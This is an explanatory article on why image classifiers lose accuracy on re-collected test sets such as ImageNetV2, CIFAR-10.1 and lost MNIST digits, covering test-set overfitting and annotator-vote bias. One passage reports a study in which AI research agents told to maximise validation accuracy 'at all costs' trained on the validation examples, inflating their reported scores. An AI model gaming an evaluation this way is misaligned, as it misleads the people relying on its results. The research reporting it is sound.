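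Extra training data was the main exception, although a modest one. Across the dataset shifts that Taori and colleagues tested, a group that includes ImageNetV2, the accurate models that stood out most had effective robustness of one to two points:

- A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes gained 2.1 points.
- Several models trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5.
- A model that used 300 million images from an internal Google collection gained 1.1.

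Quantity alone did not guarantee a gain, because a ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection scored 0.2 points below the trend.

### How general is the line?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to many more models and datasets in *Accuracy on the Line*. Using the probit scale, they fitted lines to the results of 1,060 models on CIFAR-10.1 and 219 on ImageNetV2, with R² values of 0.995 and 0.996 respectively. The neural networks fell on the same line as older methods that work quite differently, such as nearest neighbours, which labels an image by finding the most similar training images.

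The team also tried to move models off the line. On CIFAR-10.2, another re-collected version of CIFAR-10, they varied model size, training algorithm and training length, and cut the training set to as little as 1% of its normal size. These changes affected accuracy but only moved models along the line. Even a half-trained network scored about as well on the new test set as one would predict from its accuracy on the original.

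Such an orderly pattern does not follow from the usual mathematical results, which guarantee only that a model's accuracies on two populations differ by no more than some measure of distance between the populations. Two models with 90% accuracy on the original set could therefore have very different accuracies on the new one.

The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new data is very clear for re-collected image benchmarks, but it does not hold for every pair of datasets. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for tumours in microscope images of breast cancer tissue, using slides from a hospital that had not contributed to the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the hospitals in the training data scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. The hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph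 tissue. The relationship also did not hold for CIFAR-10 images with added random noise.

*CNS-Bench* (2025) found a similar result using graded disturbances to images instead of re-collected photographs. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher original accuracy explained the smaller loss, and the number of parameters had no further effect.

### Image-text models trained on web data

Models that learn from images and their captions departed most clearly from the 2019 line. The best-known early example is OpenAI's CLIP (2021), which learned to match web images with their accompanying text. It can classify an image by comparing it with a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a great white shark". Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model doesn't need any of ImageNet's labelled training images.

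*Global Average Precision for Representation Learning* (2026) lists scores for ViT-B/32, one of the smaller CLIP models, of 64.4% on ImageNet and 57.8% on ImageNetV2, a drop of 6.6 points. The 2019 line predicts 1.11 × 64.4 − 20.2 = 51.3% on ImageNetV2, so this model scores 6.5 points above the line, several times the gain that Taori and colleagues found from extra data. Further training on another collection of captioned images raised both scores by one to two points and left the drop between 6.5 and 6.9 points.

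*LAION-C* (2025), which proposes a harder replacement, argues that the older ImageNet variants have become less challenging for models trained on web-scale data. Scores on ImageNetV2 are much higher than they were, but all the current models whose scores appear below still score lower on it than on the original ImageNet.

### Where current models stand

Two 2025 papers from Meta report scores for leading vision models. *Perception Encoder* gives zero-shot results for Meta's PE-core models and for SigLIP 2, a competing image-text model from Google. *DINOv3* instead tests the largest models by leaving each one unchanged and training only a linear classifier on ImageNet's training images. This classifier is a simple final layer that turns the model's description of an image into one of the 1,000 classes. The DINOv3 model needs this layer to classify images because it learned from images without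 captions or labels.

The last two columns of the table give the ImageNetV2 accuracies predicted from the 2019 results. The first uses the straight line in percentages, and the second subtracts 0.35 probits, the typical drop among the stronger 2019 models.

| Model | Classifier | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Drop | Expected: 2019 line | Expected: 0.35 probits lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | Zero-shot | 78.4 | 71.7 | 6.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 |
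| SigLIP 2 g | Zero-shot | 85.0 | 79.8 | 5.2 | 74.2 | 75.4 |
| PE-core G | Zero-shot | 85.4 | 80.2 | 5.2 | 74.6 | 75.9 |
| DINOv3 7B | Linear | 88.4 | 81.4 | 7.0 | 77.9 | 80.1 |
| SigLIP 2 g | Linear | 89.1 | 81.6 | 7.5 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| PE-core G | Linear | 89.3 | 81.6 | 7.7 | 78.9 | 81.4 |

The remaining drop is between five and eight points, compared with 11 to 14 in 2019. The small PE-core B allows the most direct comparison, because its accuracy on the original test set almost matches that of ResNet-152. It loses 6.7 points, while ResNet-152 lost 11.3.

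The larger models are harder to compare with their predecessors because no model in the 2019 study had an original accuracy above 83%. Extending the straight line beyond that point makes all of them look more robust than expected, by about three to six points. The probit scale is safer here because it accounts for how little accuracy can still rise near 100%. On that scale, the zero-shot models are still more than four points above expectation, but with linear classifiers, PE-core G and SigLIP 2 are within half a point of it and DINOv3 is 1.3 points above. Most of the reduction in the linear-classifier models' accuracy drops, compared with the 2019 models, is therefore what one would expect from their higher original accuracy alone.

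PE-core G appears in both halves of the table at the same image resolution. Training a linear classifier on ImageNet raised its score by 3.9 points on the old images but only 1.4 on the new ones. SigLIP 2 similarly gained 4.1 and 1.8 points, although its two tests used different resolutions. For a smaller SigLIP 2 model, *Perception Encoder* reports zero-shot scores of 78.2% on ImageNet and 71.4% on ImageNetV2, and *Do Vision Transformers Need All-to-All Attention?* (2026) reports linear-classifier scores of 81.95% and 73.04%. The gain on the new images is again less than half the gain on the old ones.

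The linear classifier may learn patterns specific to the original dataset as well as the classes. If most ImageNet pictures of a class share a typical setting or style, a classifier trained on them can use it, but this will help less on images gathered by another team. A zero-shot classifier is given only the class names and whatever its makers add to them. Some of the difference may also arise because the DINOv3 researchers used the original validation images to choose the settings of their linear classifiers, which would slightly favour those images. Zero-shot scores are harder to interpret when models are trained on billions of web images, because the training data may include some of the Flickr photographs in either test set.

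A classifier with a smaller drop can still be less accurate on the new images. PE-core G has a smaller drop and much higher effective robustness as a zero-shot classifier than with a linear classifier. But it labels 81.6% of ImageNetV2 images correctly with the linear classifier and 80.2% as a zero-shot classifier.

The zero-shot drop hasn't shrunk much recently either. In the same comparison as PE-core, the earlier Google models BASIC, CoCa and LiT-22B scored about 86% on the original test set and lost 5.0 to 5.6 points on the new one.

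The highest ImageNetV2 score in the DINOv3 comparison is 83.2%, from ViT-22B, an older Google model trained on billions of labelled images and tested under a slightly different protocol. This is just above the 82.9% that PNASNet, the best model in the 2019 study, scored on the original images.

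## Did years of reusing the same test set cause the drops?

The evidence suggests that adaptive overfitting, which comes from reusing a test set, is not the main cause of the drops, contrary to conventional wisdom in machine learning. It does occur, but on large test sets it has usually been less than one percentage point where researchers could measure it separately.

### The pattern that overfitting predicts

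Suppose half of every accuracy gain on the old test set came from tuning to its particular images. A model that beat its predecessor by four points on the old set would then beat it by only two on new images, and the slope of new accuracy against old would be 0.5.

Recht and colleagues measured slopes of 1.69 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. Correcting for noise in the annotators' votes brings the ImageNet slope close to 1, still far from what heavy overfitting would produce. CIFAR-10 has the steeper slope even though models had probably been tuned more on it.

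A slope above 1 doesn't rule out some overfitting, because a harder test set may spread models further apart by itself. AlexNet and PNASNet are 26.4 points apart on the original ImageNet images. If both had dropped by 0.35 probits, they would be 30.0 points apart on the new images, but they are 28.2 points apart. The 1.8-point shortfall could come from overfitting in PNASNet, the newer model, or from the new images varying more in difficulty, which lowers the slope in the skill-and-difficulty model. Overfitting of this size would explain only a small part of PNASNet's 10.7-point drop.

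The slope also can't reveal a loss that all models share. If each team gained three points by tuning its model to the test images, every old score would be three points too high and the slope would stay the same. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not rule this out. They think testing for it would probably require a new test set from exactly the same population as the old one.

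### Checks on the original data

Cross-validation comes close to such a test. It sets aside a different part of the data each time, trains a model on the rest and scores it on the part set aside. Recht and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 training images into five parts of 10,000. They retrained each of three networks five times, each time leaving out one part and adding the original test images to keep the training set the same size. For ImageNet, they did the same with one network and five sets of 50,000 training images.

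The table gives accuracies in percent. The ImageNet figures are top-5.

| Model | Original test set | Held-out training images, five runs | New test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG (CIFAR-10) | 93.6 | 93.5 to 94.0 | 84.9 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 (CIFAR-10) | 95.7 | 96.0 to 96.5 | 89.7 |
| Shake-Shake (CIFAR-10) | 97.1 | 97.2 to 97.4 | 93.0 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 92.5 | 92.6 in every run | 84.7 |

If years of tuning had inflated scores on the original test images, the models should have done worse on the held-out training images. On average, they did slightly better. This also counts against a shared loss, which would have lowered the scores in the third column.

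The check is cleaner on CIFAR-10, where Krizhevsky split the training and test images at random, than on ImageNet, where the two sets came from separate collections. On both, it is weakened by the possibility that researchers also tuned their models to the training images, since they often choose settings that give fast training and high training accuracy.

The models' settings may also have suited the old images unusually well. Recht and colleagues took a VGG network with settings tuned on the original CIFAR-10 test set and searched 175 combinations for the one that worked best on CIFAR-10.1. They varied the learning rate, which controls how quickly a network changes during training, and two settings that discourage it from memorising. Accuracy rose from 85.3% to 85.8%, a small gain compared with the roughly eight points that networks of this type had lost. Even that gain may be partly luck,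 since it is the best of many results on only about 2,000 images.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, deliberately tuned on test data to see how much it matters. They pooled all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and, for each of eight network designs, drew new training, validation and test sets from the pool 30 times. Each time, they trained 30 models with random settings, then picked the best model by validation accuracy and the best by test accuracy.

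On average, the winners picked on the test set scored 0.08 to 0.18 points higher on it than those picked on the validation set, depending on the design. The gain was similar for all eight designs and left their ranking unchanged. A slope cannot show this kind of shared inflation, but the inflation would have to be more than 40 times larger to explain an eight-point drop.

The team also tested the winners on CIFAR-10.1, and both kinds did about equally well. Choosing settings on CIFAR-10.1 itself gained about 0.4 points, close to the half point that Recht and colleagues had found for VGG.

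Random search is a mild form of tuning, because each trial ignores the results of earlier ones. Researchers who build on every score for ten years could overfit more. Small test sets are also easier to overfit. On RTE, a text benchmark whose pool has only 2,767 examples, the same procedure raised scores by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

Near-duplicates could have inflated the old scores without any tuning. Recht and colleagues found that most models correctly label 99% to 100% of the near-duplicates that make up 8% of the CIFAR-10 test set. CIFAR-10.1 has no such easy points. For a model with 93% accuracy on the original test set, let a be its accuracy on the other 92% of the images and assume that it gets every near-duplicate right:

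0.93 = 0.92 × a + 0.08 × 1.00

a = (0.93 − 0.08) / 0.92 = 0.924

Without the near-duplicates, the model would score 92.4%, or 0.6 points less. With the lower share of duplicates that Barz and Denzler found, 3.25%, the same calculation gives a drop of only 0.2 points. By comparison, VGG and ResNet models with about 93% accuracy lost eight to nine points on CIFAR-10.1.

### The lost MNIST digits

MNIST, an older benchmark of handwritten digits, once had a second, unused sample from its original collection, unlike CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed that sample in *Cold Case*.

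Yann LeCun, Corinna Cortes and Chris Burges created MNIST in 1994 from a larger collection by NIST, the US standards institute. They mixed digits written by Census Bureau employees with digits written by high school students, whose writing is harder to recognise, to make 60,000 training images and 60,000 test images. They released only 10,000 of the test images, possibly because computers then were slow to process more, and the other 50,000 disappeared.

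The NIST originals still existed, but Yadav and Bottou had to work out which digits the creators had used and how they had processed them. They relied mainly on two paragraphs in a 1994 paper that Bottou had co-written. These describe the choice of digits fairly precisely but leave out much of the image processing, such as how to crop and shrink each digit. The description of the choice was also incomplete, since following it gave a training set with one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero turned out to be a duplicate that the creators had removed.

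They worked out the missing steps by trial and error, using the published training images as a guide and never the test images. They started with a resizing method from some old computer code. They found that the faintest zero in their version matched the faintest zero in MNIST, and adjusted the processing until the grey pixels along its edges agreed. They then used a matching algorithm to pair each rebuilt digit with its most likely original, and examined the worst pairs to find what was still wrong.

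The result, called QMNIST, is very close to the original. Of the 60,000 training images, 59,853 line up exactly and the other 147 are off by one pixel. After the images are aligned, no pixel differs by more than 3 on a scale of 0 to 255. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, mislabelled 0.82% of the published test digits and 0.81% of their reconstructions.

The next table shows how models trained on MNIST did on the 50,000 lost digits. It gives error rates in percent.

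| Model | Published 10,000 | Lost 50,000 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 2.95 | 3.19 | 0.24 |
| Simple neural network (800 hidden units) | 1.61 | 2.02 | 0.41 |
| Support vector machine | 1.47 | 1.80 | 0.33 |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82 | 1.08 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| VGG-11 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Combination of three modern networks | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.08 |

Every model did worse on the lost digits than on the published ones, but by at most 0.41 points. The best model stayed the best, and the only two in the table to swap places, ResNet-18 and VGG-11, had been 0.04 points apart. For nearest neighbours and the support vector machine, the settings that worked best on the published digits also worked best on the lost ones.

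Some of the increase may be due to chance. The 95% confidence intervals for the two error rates overlap for every model in the table except the simple neural network. All the models were tested on the same 10,000 digits, so if these happened to be slightly easy, every published error rate would be too low. Nearest neighbours has very little to tune, yet its error rate rose by 0.24 points, which suggests that the published digits are a little easier.

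Overfitting is much easier to separate from the distribution gap on MNIST than on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2. The lost digits come from the same collection, and MNIST's creators had already selected them in 1994. Yadav and Bottou therefore did not need new images or annotators, whose choices might have made the test harder. The distribution gap should be close to zero, which leaves only overfitting and chance to explain the increase in error.

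The two populations don't match perfectly, because almost half of the published test digits are consecutive images by just 48 Census Bureau employees, not a random sample of the full 60,000. But these digits are very clean and cause few errors. A more serious limitation is that MNIST is easy. VGG-11's error rate did rise by 43% in relative terms, but with error rates this low, overfitting could not have added many percentage points. The result doesn't settle the question for ImageNet.

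### Kaggle competitions

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a similar comparison for many more datasets. It usually splits each test set at random into a public and a private part. Participants see their public score after every submission, but only the private score decides who wins. If they overfit to the public part, their public scores should be higher than their private ones. When the split is random, a difference in distribution can't explain that gap.

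In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. In most of the 34 scored by accuracy, the average difference between public and private scores was within two points of zero. It was negative about as often as positive, as expected from chance.

Five competitions had larger differences, but each had an unusual test set. One had a split that was not properly random, and another had data from only seven people. In the other three, the public or private part contained between 90 and 209 examples.

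The team also looked separately at the top tenth of submissions, which should be the most overfitted. In the four largest accuracy competitions, one of which had 35,247 submissions, these submissions' two scores differed by about one point at most. But a more sensitive statistical test found more gaps than chance would produce, especially among the top submissions, so some overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test examples as reasonable protection against overfitting.

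Participants can still overfit the public ranking if they try. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a Kaggle challenge on detecting the Higgs boson where one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. The team said it had tuned its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on Kaggle tasks, uses the private rankings because submissions sometimes overfit the public ones.

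### Why reuse did so little harm

In theory, reusing a test set could cause much larger errors. Suppose researchers score k models on n test examples. If they fix all the models in advance, the largest error in any score is on the order of √(log(k)/n). If they choose each model after seeing earlier scores, the largest error can be on the order of √(k/n). With 1,000 models and 10,000 examples, these come to about 3 and 32 percentage points, ignoring constant factors. Researchers could approach the larger figure by submitting many sets of random guesses, keeping those that happen to score well and combining them by vote.

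*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) showed that a leaderboard can prevent this by releasing less information. Its algorithm compares each submission with the participant's best score so far. If the new score is higher by more than a set margin, the participant receives the new score, rounded. Otherwise, the participant receives the old best score again. With a margin of one percentage point, the reported score can improve only about 100 times, however many models the participant submits. This greatly limits how much anyone can learn about the test set, so the possible error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions instead of its square root.

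Blum and Hardt suggest that the research community may unintentionally follow a similar rule, because researchers tend to build on models that beat the previous best and ignore the rest. The comparison is loose, since a researcher using a public test set sees every score. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) also reports a weakness in the algorithm that allows severe overfitting when the test set is small.

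Another reason is that models resemble one another. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, the two models in a pair were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images. For models with these accuracies, the figure would have been only 62% if their errors were independent.

If a test set happens to contain many images that suit one model, it will suit similar models too, so trying another of them adds little chance of an unusually lucky score. If the models are fixed in advance, the standard calculation guarantees that researchers can test about 257,000 of them on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images with a 95% probability that every score is within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy. Taking similarity into account raises this number about fourfold. Mania and colleagues expect the full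 explanation to combine several effects, including some protection that comes from having many classes.

Comparing models on the same images also helps explain why rankings stay reliable longer than scores when a test set is reused. Yadav and Bottou give an example in which one model misclassifies 200 of 10,000 test digits and another misclassifies 170. Only the first model is wrong on 40 of the digits, and only the second is wrong on 10. On the rest, both models are right or both are wrong, so the comparison depends only on those 50 digits. Even if this were one of 4,545 such comparisons, we could still conclude with 95% confidence that the second model is better. But after only 50 experiments, the 95% confidence interval around the first model's 2% error rate extends half a percentage point either way, which is too wide to distinguish it from the second model's 1.7%.

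Researchers can test some of these ideas directly using AI agents that do machine learning research, because they control what the agents see. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had agents based on Anthropic's Claude develop models on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Some agents saw each model's exact validation score. Others learned only whether the model had beaten the previous best, much as in the Ladder. On all eight datasets, the second group did at least as well as the first on data that neither had seen.

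The team also asked how much information from the validation set a successful model needs. They summarised the agents' strategies in at most 32 tokens (words or pieces of words) and gave each summary to a new agent, along with the training data. At 38 of the 41 stages they tested, the new agent matched the original result or came within 5% of it. A summary that short might include a type of network and a few settings, but it can't hold the details of thousands of validation images. If this is all that researchers usually take from a test set, they have little opportunity to overfit to it.

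The agents did overfit when Bertran and colleagues gave them the validation examples themselves and told them to maximise validation accuracy "at all costs". At 38 of 102 stages, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the validation examples. New agents could not reproduce any of these 38 results from a short summary, even one of 128 tokens.

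## How much of the ImageNetV2 drop comes from noise in annotators' votes?

Noise in the votes probably accounts for more than half of the drop. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) estimated that it caused 8.1 of the 11.7 points that their models lost on average, leaving 3.6 points for other causes. The noise affected the choice of images by letting in harder ones than Recht and colleagues had intended. The models really did get those images wrong, so the noise did not distort their scores.

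### Three test sets from the same candidates

Recht and colleagues had already found that accuracy depends heavily on the votes, since models score about 14 points higher on TopImages than on MatchedFrequency. That is roughly the gap between the worst and best convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and some small networks designed to match it. Choosing different correctly labelled images therefore changed accuracy about as much as choosing a different network. They could even have built a fourth set from the candidates, with lower scores than MatchedFrequency, using correct images that more than half of the workers had selected on average.

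When accuracy is this sensitive to selection frequency, a small mismatch can cause a sizeable drop. MatchedFrequency may have such a mismatch even though its measured average is slightly above that of the original images, because the team used the same ten or so votes per image to choose the new images and to check the match.

### Why equal votes don't mean equal images

Engstrom and colleagues distinguish an image's true selection frequency, the share of all possible annotators who would select it, from its observed selection frequency, the share who did select it among the ten or so who saw it. For a given image, the observed frequency is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true frequency on average, but using it to pick images introduces bias.

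They explain this with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A is rigged to land heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone who wants coins from pile B that match those in pile A flips each coin in pile B ten times and keeps those that land heads every time. About one fair coin in 1,024 will do so. These coins are indistinguishable from the rigged ones on the recorded flips, but if the person flips them ten more times, about half of the new flips will be tails.

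The Flickr candidates resemble pile B. They were mostly raw search results, while the ImageNet images had already survived a round of voting. Suppose one image from each source gets seven votes out of ten. The Flickr image is more likely to be a doubtful picture that happened to get generous annotators, simply because the Flickr pool contains more doubtful pictures. Bayes' rule puts this in general terms:

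probability of true frequency s, given the votes ∝ (how common s is in the pool) × (probability of those votes, given s)

The last factor is the same for both images, but the one before it is not.

Engstrom and colleagues use a simple model to show how large the effect can be. They describe each pool with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. For illustration, they assume that true selection frequencies follow Beta(2, 2) on Flickr, with an average of 0.5, and Beta(3, 2) in ImageNet, with an average of 0.6. Images with seven votes out of ten then have an average true frequency of 9/14, or 0.643, if they come from Flickr and 10/15, or 0.667, if they come from ImageNet.

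The consequences for a whole matched set follow in four steps:

1. With these two curves, a true frequency of s is 2s times as common in ImageNet as on Flickr. To turn the Flickr pool into a copy of ImageNet, one should accept each Flickr image with a probability proportional to s.
2. Nobody knows s. If an image has k votes out of n, the best one can do is accept it with a probability proportional to (k + 2)/(n + 4), which is the average true frequency of Flickr images with that many votes.
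3. An image with true frequency s gets ns votes on average. With ten votes, its overall chance of acceptance is therefore proportional to (10s + 2)/14.
4. The 10s in this expression selects images in the right proportions. The 2 is the same for every image, even one that hardly anyone would select, so it adds a sample of the unfiltered pool. Since s averages 0.5 on Flickr, the two parts contribute in the ratio 5 to 2.

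The matched set is therefore 10/14 target distribution and 4/14 unfiltered Flickr. For n votes, the shares are n/(n + 4) and 4/(n + 4). (With general curves Beta(α, β) and Beta(α + 1, β), α + β replaces the 4.)

| Votes per image | Share like ImageNet | Share like unfiltered Flickr | Average true selection frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 44% | 0.556 |
| 10 | 71% | 29% | 0.571 |
| 40 | 91% | 9% | 0.591 |
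| Unlimited | 100% | 0% | 0.600 |

More votes per image reduce the bias, but no finite number eliminates it. Collecting more images doesn't reduce it, because the same share of unsuitable ones is still selected.

The problem comes from statistic matching, which means choosing new data so that a measured property has the same distribution as in the old data. Medical researchers do something similar when they match the ages of patients in two studies, but they can usually know a patient's age exactly. Repeating the original filter would have avoided this particular bias, because applying the same thresholds to equally noisy votes on an equivalent pool produces an equivalent dataset, including the images that passed by chance. Recht and colleagues did not have the original thresholds, so they had to match a measured property of the finished dataset instead.

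### Forty new votes per image

New votes can reveal the bias. Engstrom and colleagues collected 40 new votes for every ImageNetV2 image and for each image in a subset of the original validation set. They reused Recht and colleagues' code for the task, again with 48 images per grid. Each grid held ten original images and ten ImageNetV2 images, both of the same class, plus 22 other Flickr results and six control images from other classes. The annotators could not tell which dataset an image came from.

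| | Original images | ImageNetV2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, about 10 votes | 71% | 73% | +2 points |
| New votes, 40 per image | 85.2% | 80.7% | −4.5 points |

ImageNetV2 went from slightly ahead to clearly behind in the new averages. Their margin of error is ±0.1 points, so chance can't explain the reversal. They are also free of the matching bias, because nobody had used these votes to choose the images.

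Both averages are much higher than in the first study, which suggests that the new annotators behaved differently. Engstrom and colleagues paid about twice as much per grid and accepted only workers with an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks, while the first study had no approval requirement. In an experiment they cite, 33.9% of unscreened workers failed an attention test, compared with 2.6% of workers who met this standard.

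There were also smaller differences: the new grids contained more images that had already passed a selection, the order of the images varied from worker to worker, and no worker judged the same image twice, whereas in the first study 5.6% of the annotations came from a worker who had judged the same image more than once. Engstrom and colleagues argue that such changes should affect old and new images alike, because both appeared in the same grids. Removing careless workers from their own data changed the difference only from 4.5 to 4.6 points.

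### From votes to accuracy

To find how many points of accuracy are lost to lower selection frequencies, Engstrom and colleagues estimated what a model would score on ImageNetV2 if its images had the same distribution of true selection frequencies as the original ones. They did this by reweighting, which gives some images more influence on the average and others less.

Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the images with high annotator agreement and 40% of those with low agreement. If the new test set contains equal numbers of each, the model scores 60%. If 80% of the original images have high agreement, reweighting the new set to match raises the score to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 40% = 72%. The mix of images therefore accounts for 12 points of the difference between the two sets' scores.

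The team made three estimates, each of which removes more of the noise than the one before:

| Method | Remaining drop | Explained by selection frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points | – |
| Simple reweighting | 5.7 points | 6.0 points |
| Reweighting with the jackknife | 4.6 points | 7.1 points |
| Fitted curves | 3.6 points | 8.1 points |

**Simple reweighting** groups the ImageNetV2 images by how many of the 40 annotators selected them, then averages the model's accuracy across the groups, weighting each group by the share of the original images that fall in it. This is also statistic matching, so it has the same bias, though the bias is smaller with 40 votes than with ten. With only ten of the new votes, the method leaves a drop of 7.3 points, and with five it leaves 8.5.

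The jackknife is a standard method for estimating what an average would be with unlimited data. It leaves out one annotator at a time, repeats the calculation and measures how much the result changes. If the bias is c/n with n votes, removing a vote increases it by c/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying that increase by n − 1 gives c/n, the whole bias. Here the jackknife added 1.1 points to the correction, which corresponds to a change of about 0.03 points per vote removed. The bias does not follow c/n exactly, and the deviation suggests that the jackknife still corrects too little.

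**Fitting curves** avoids grouping images by noisy votes. Engstrom and colleagues assumed that the true selection frequencies in each dataset follow a smooth curve, built from three beta distributions, and that each annotator votes yes with a probability equal to the image's true frequency. They looked for the curves that made the actual votes most likely. They then fitted another smooth curve relating a model's accuracy to true selection frequency, and combined the two to estimate the model's accuracy on a correctly matched ImageNetV2.

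The final estimate is 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. It depends on the shape of the curves, which nobody can check directly, but the team got similar results with more than four times as many parameters or fewer than half of the annotators. The jackknife, which makes different assumptions, gives an estimate only one point away.

The correction also lowers the slope of new accuracy against original accuracy from 1.13 ± 0.05 to 1.01 ± 0.09 for these models, whose original accuracies run from 63% to 85%. Better models therefore no longer lose less accuracy on the new images than worse ones, which weakens one of the arguments against adaptive overfitting. Still, even a slope of 0.92, at the bottom of the interval, would mean that the best of these models lost only about two points more than the worst. The remaining 3.6-point drop could include some overfitting as well as the effect of further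 differences between the images, and this experiment can't separate the two.

### How firm is the estimate?

Engstrom and colleagues used different annotators from the first study, so the votes they collected may not apply to a test set that other people chose. To answer this objection, they used three methods to look for the same bias in the first study's votes.

If noise in the votes makes the chosen images harder, repeating the matching with fewer votes per image should increase the accuracy drop. It did, from about 12 points with ten votes to 14 with five. The drop showed no sign of levelling off as the number of votes rose to ten.

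They also used five of each candidate's votes to choose images and held out the rest as a check. The new set matched the original images' average of 0.71 on the votes used for choosing, but averaged 0.69 on the held-out votes.

The last test changed the candidate pool by first discarding every candidate that fewer than two of four set-aside annotators had selected. The team then matched the rest to ImageNet using five other votes. Models scored about three points higher on the resulting set than on one drawn from the full pool, although the two sets had almost the same observed selection frequency. If matching worked perfectly, the starting pool would have made no difference to the scores.

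These tests show that the bias affected the original experiment, but they can't determine how large it was, because ten votes are too few for the jackknife or the fitted curves. Engstrom and colleagues show only that a remaining drop of about four points is compatible with the old votes. Models scored 20.8 points lower on the unmatched Flickr candidates than on ImageNet, and matching with ten votes reduced this gap to 12.2 points. This 8.6-point reduction is about twice the 4.4-point reduction from matching with ten of the new votes on ImageNetV2, so Engstrom and colleagues expect the full correction to be larger too.

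The simple beta model allows a rough calculation of where the drop would level off. If a matched set is part target and part unfiltered pool, the drop with n votes should be

drop(n) = g + (G − g) × m/(n + m)

where G is the drop without matching, g is the drop with unlimited votes and m plays the role of α + β. The new votes gave drops of 11.7, 8.5 and 7.3 points with zero, five and ten votes, which imply m = 6 and g = 4.7. The formula then predicts 5.6 points with 40 votes, very close to the measured 5.7. For the old votes, the corresponding drops of 20.8, 14.0 and 12.2 points imply a limit of about 9. This figure is fragile, since it relies on only two matched results and on a model that Engstrom and colleagues meant as an illustration. But it means that the first study's votes give less support to a remainder as small as 3.6 points than the new votes do.

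The correction is also surprisingly large for the difference in votes. For a 4.5-point difference in selection frequency to account for 8.1 points of accuracy, accuracy must rise by about 1.8 points per point of selection frequency. Between MatchedFrequency and Threshold0.7, it rose by only 0.7 points per point of selection frequency (8.6 points of accuracy for 12 points of selection frequency).

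The two rates are not directly comparable. Recht and colleagues chose the three test sets using the same noisy votes that gave the averages, so the true differences between the sets are probably smaller than they appear, and the true rate is probably higher. The new annotators also selected most images of both kinds, so the averages are close together near the top of the scale. Inattentive workers can also bring the averages closer. If half of the workers selected nothing, the difference in averages would halve, although the images would be just as hard for the models. Two sets can also have similar averages but very different numbers of images that many people reject.

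The unexplained part of the drop could be smaller than 3.6 points. The fitted curves treat every vote as equally reliable, but some annotators tick more boxes than others whatever the picture shows, so an image can get more votes just because it was shown to lenient annotators. Engstrom and colleagues expect that accounting for this noise would explain more of the drop.

The original images also passed two rounds of review, first by workers when the ImageNet team built the dataset and then by workers in the later study. Only the later workers reviewed the new images, and their standards may have differed. Suppose the early workers tended to reject sharks in museums, while the later ones accepted them as readily as live sharks. A museum shark and a live shark could then have the same selection frequency in the new votes, even if the early workers would have kept only the live one. Matching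 the two sets perfectly on the new votes would not remove this difference. Matching on the early workers' votes might, but those workers never saw the new images.

The correction for noise in annotators' votes doesn't apply to the drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10.1, because two of the authors selected that test set's images themselves and nobody matched vote shares.

### What selection frequency leaves unexplained

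In Recht and colleagues' equation, the 8.1 points still belong to the distribution gap. Engstrom and colleagues showed that the old and new populations differ in a property that Recht and colleagues had tried to hold constant, and that this difference can account for most of the lost accuracy. They did not show that models do equally well on both populations. Their finding largely explains how such a careful repetition could go wrong, and it weakens the claim that models fail on images equivalent to the old ones in every respect anyone thought to measure.

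A selection frequency records how annotators responded to a picture, but it doesn't identify what made some of them hesitate or why a model trained on more than a million photographs should get the same picture wrong. The object might be tiny, partly hidden or seen from behind. The class definition might be vague, or the picture might clearly show something few annotators know. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis "does not explain what aspects of the images make them harder". They suggest that object size, unusual poses and photographic filters such as sepia may play a role.

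Reweighting by selection frequency adjusts for all of these at once, to the extent that they influence the votes. If small objects lower both human agreement and model accuracy, the correction will account for their effect without identifying size as the cause. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to images with more than one valid label. Annotators may also select such images less often, so this explanation can overlap with the one based on selection frequency, and their shares of the drop can't simply be added.

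Agreement among annotators also only partly predicts how hard an image is for a model. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* compared each class's selection frequency with a ResNet-50's accuracy on that class. The network was generally more accurate on classes with higher selection frequencies, but some classes clearly departed from the trend.

Engstrom and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and describe differences in selection frequency as another kind of distribution shift that deserves study. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) still calls the reasons for the drop unclear, three years after the correction appeared.

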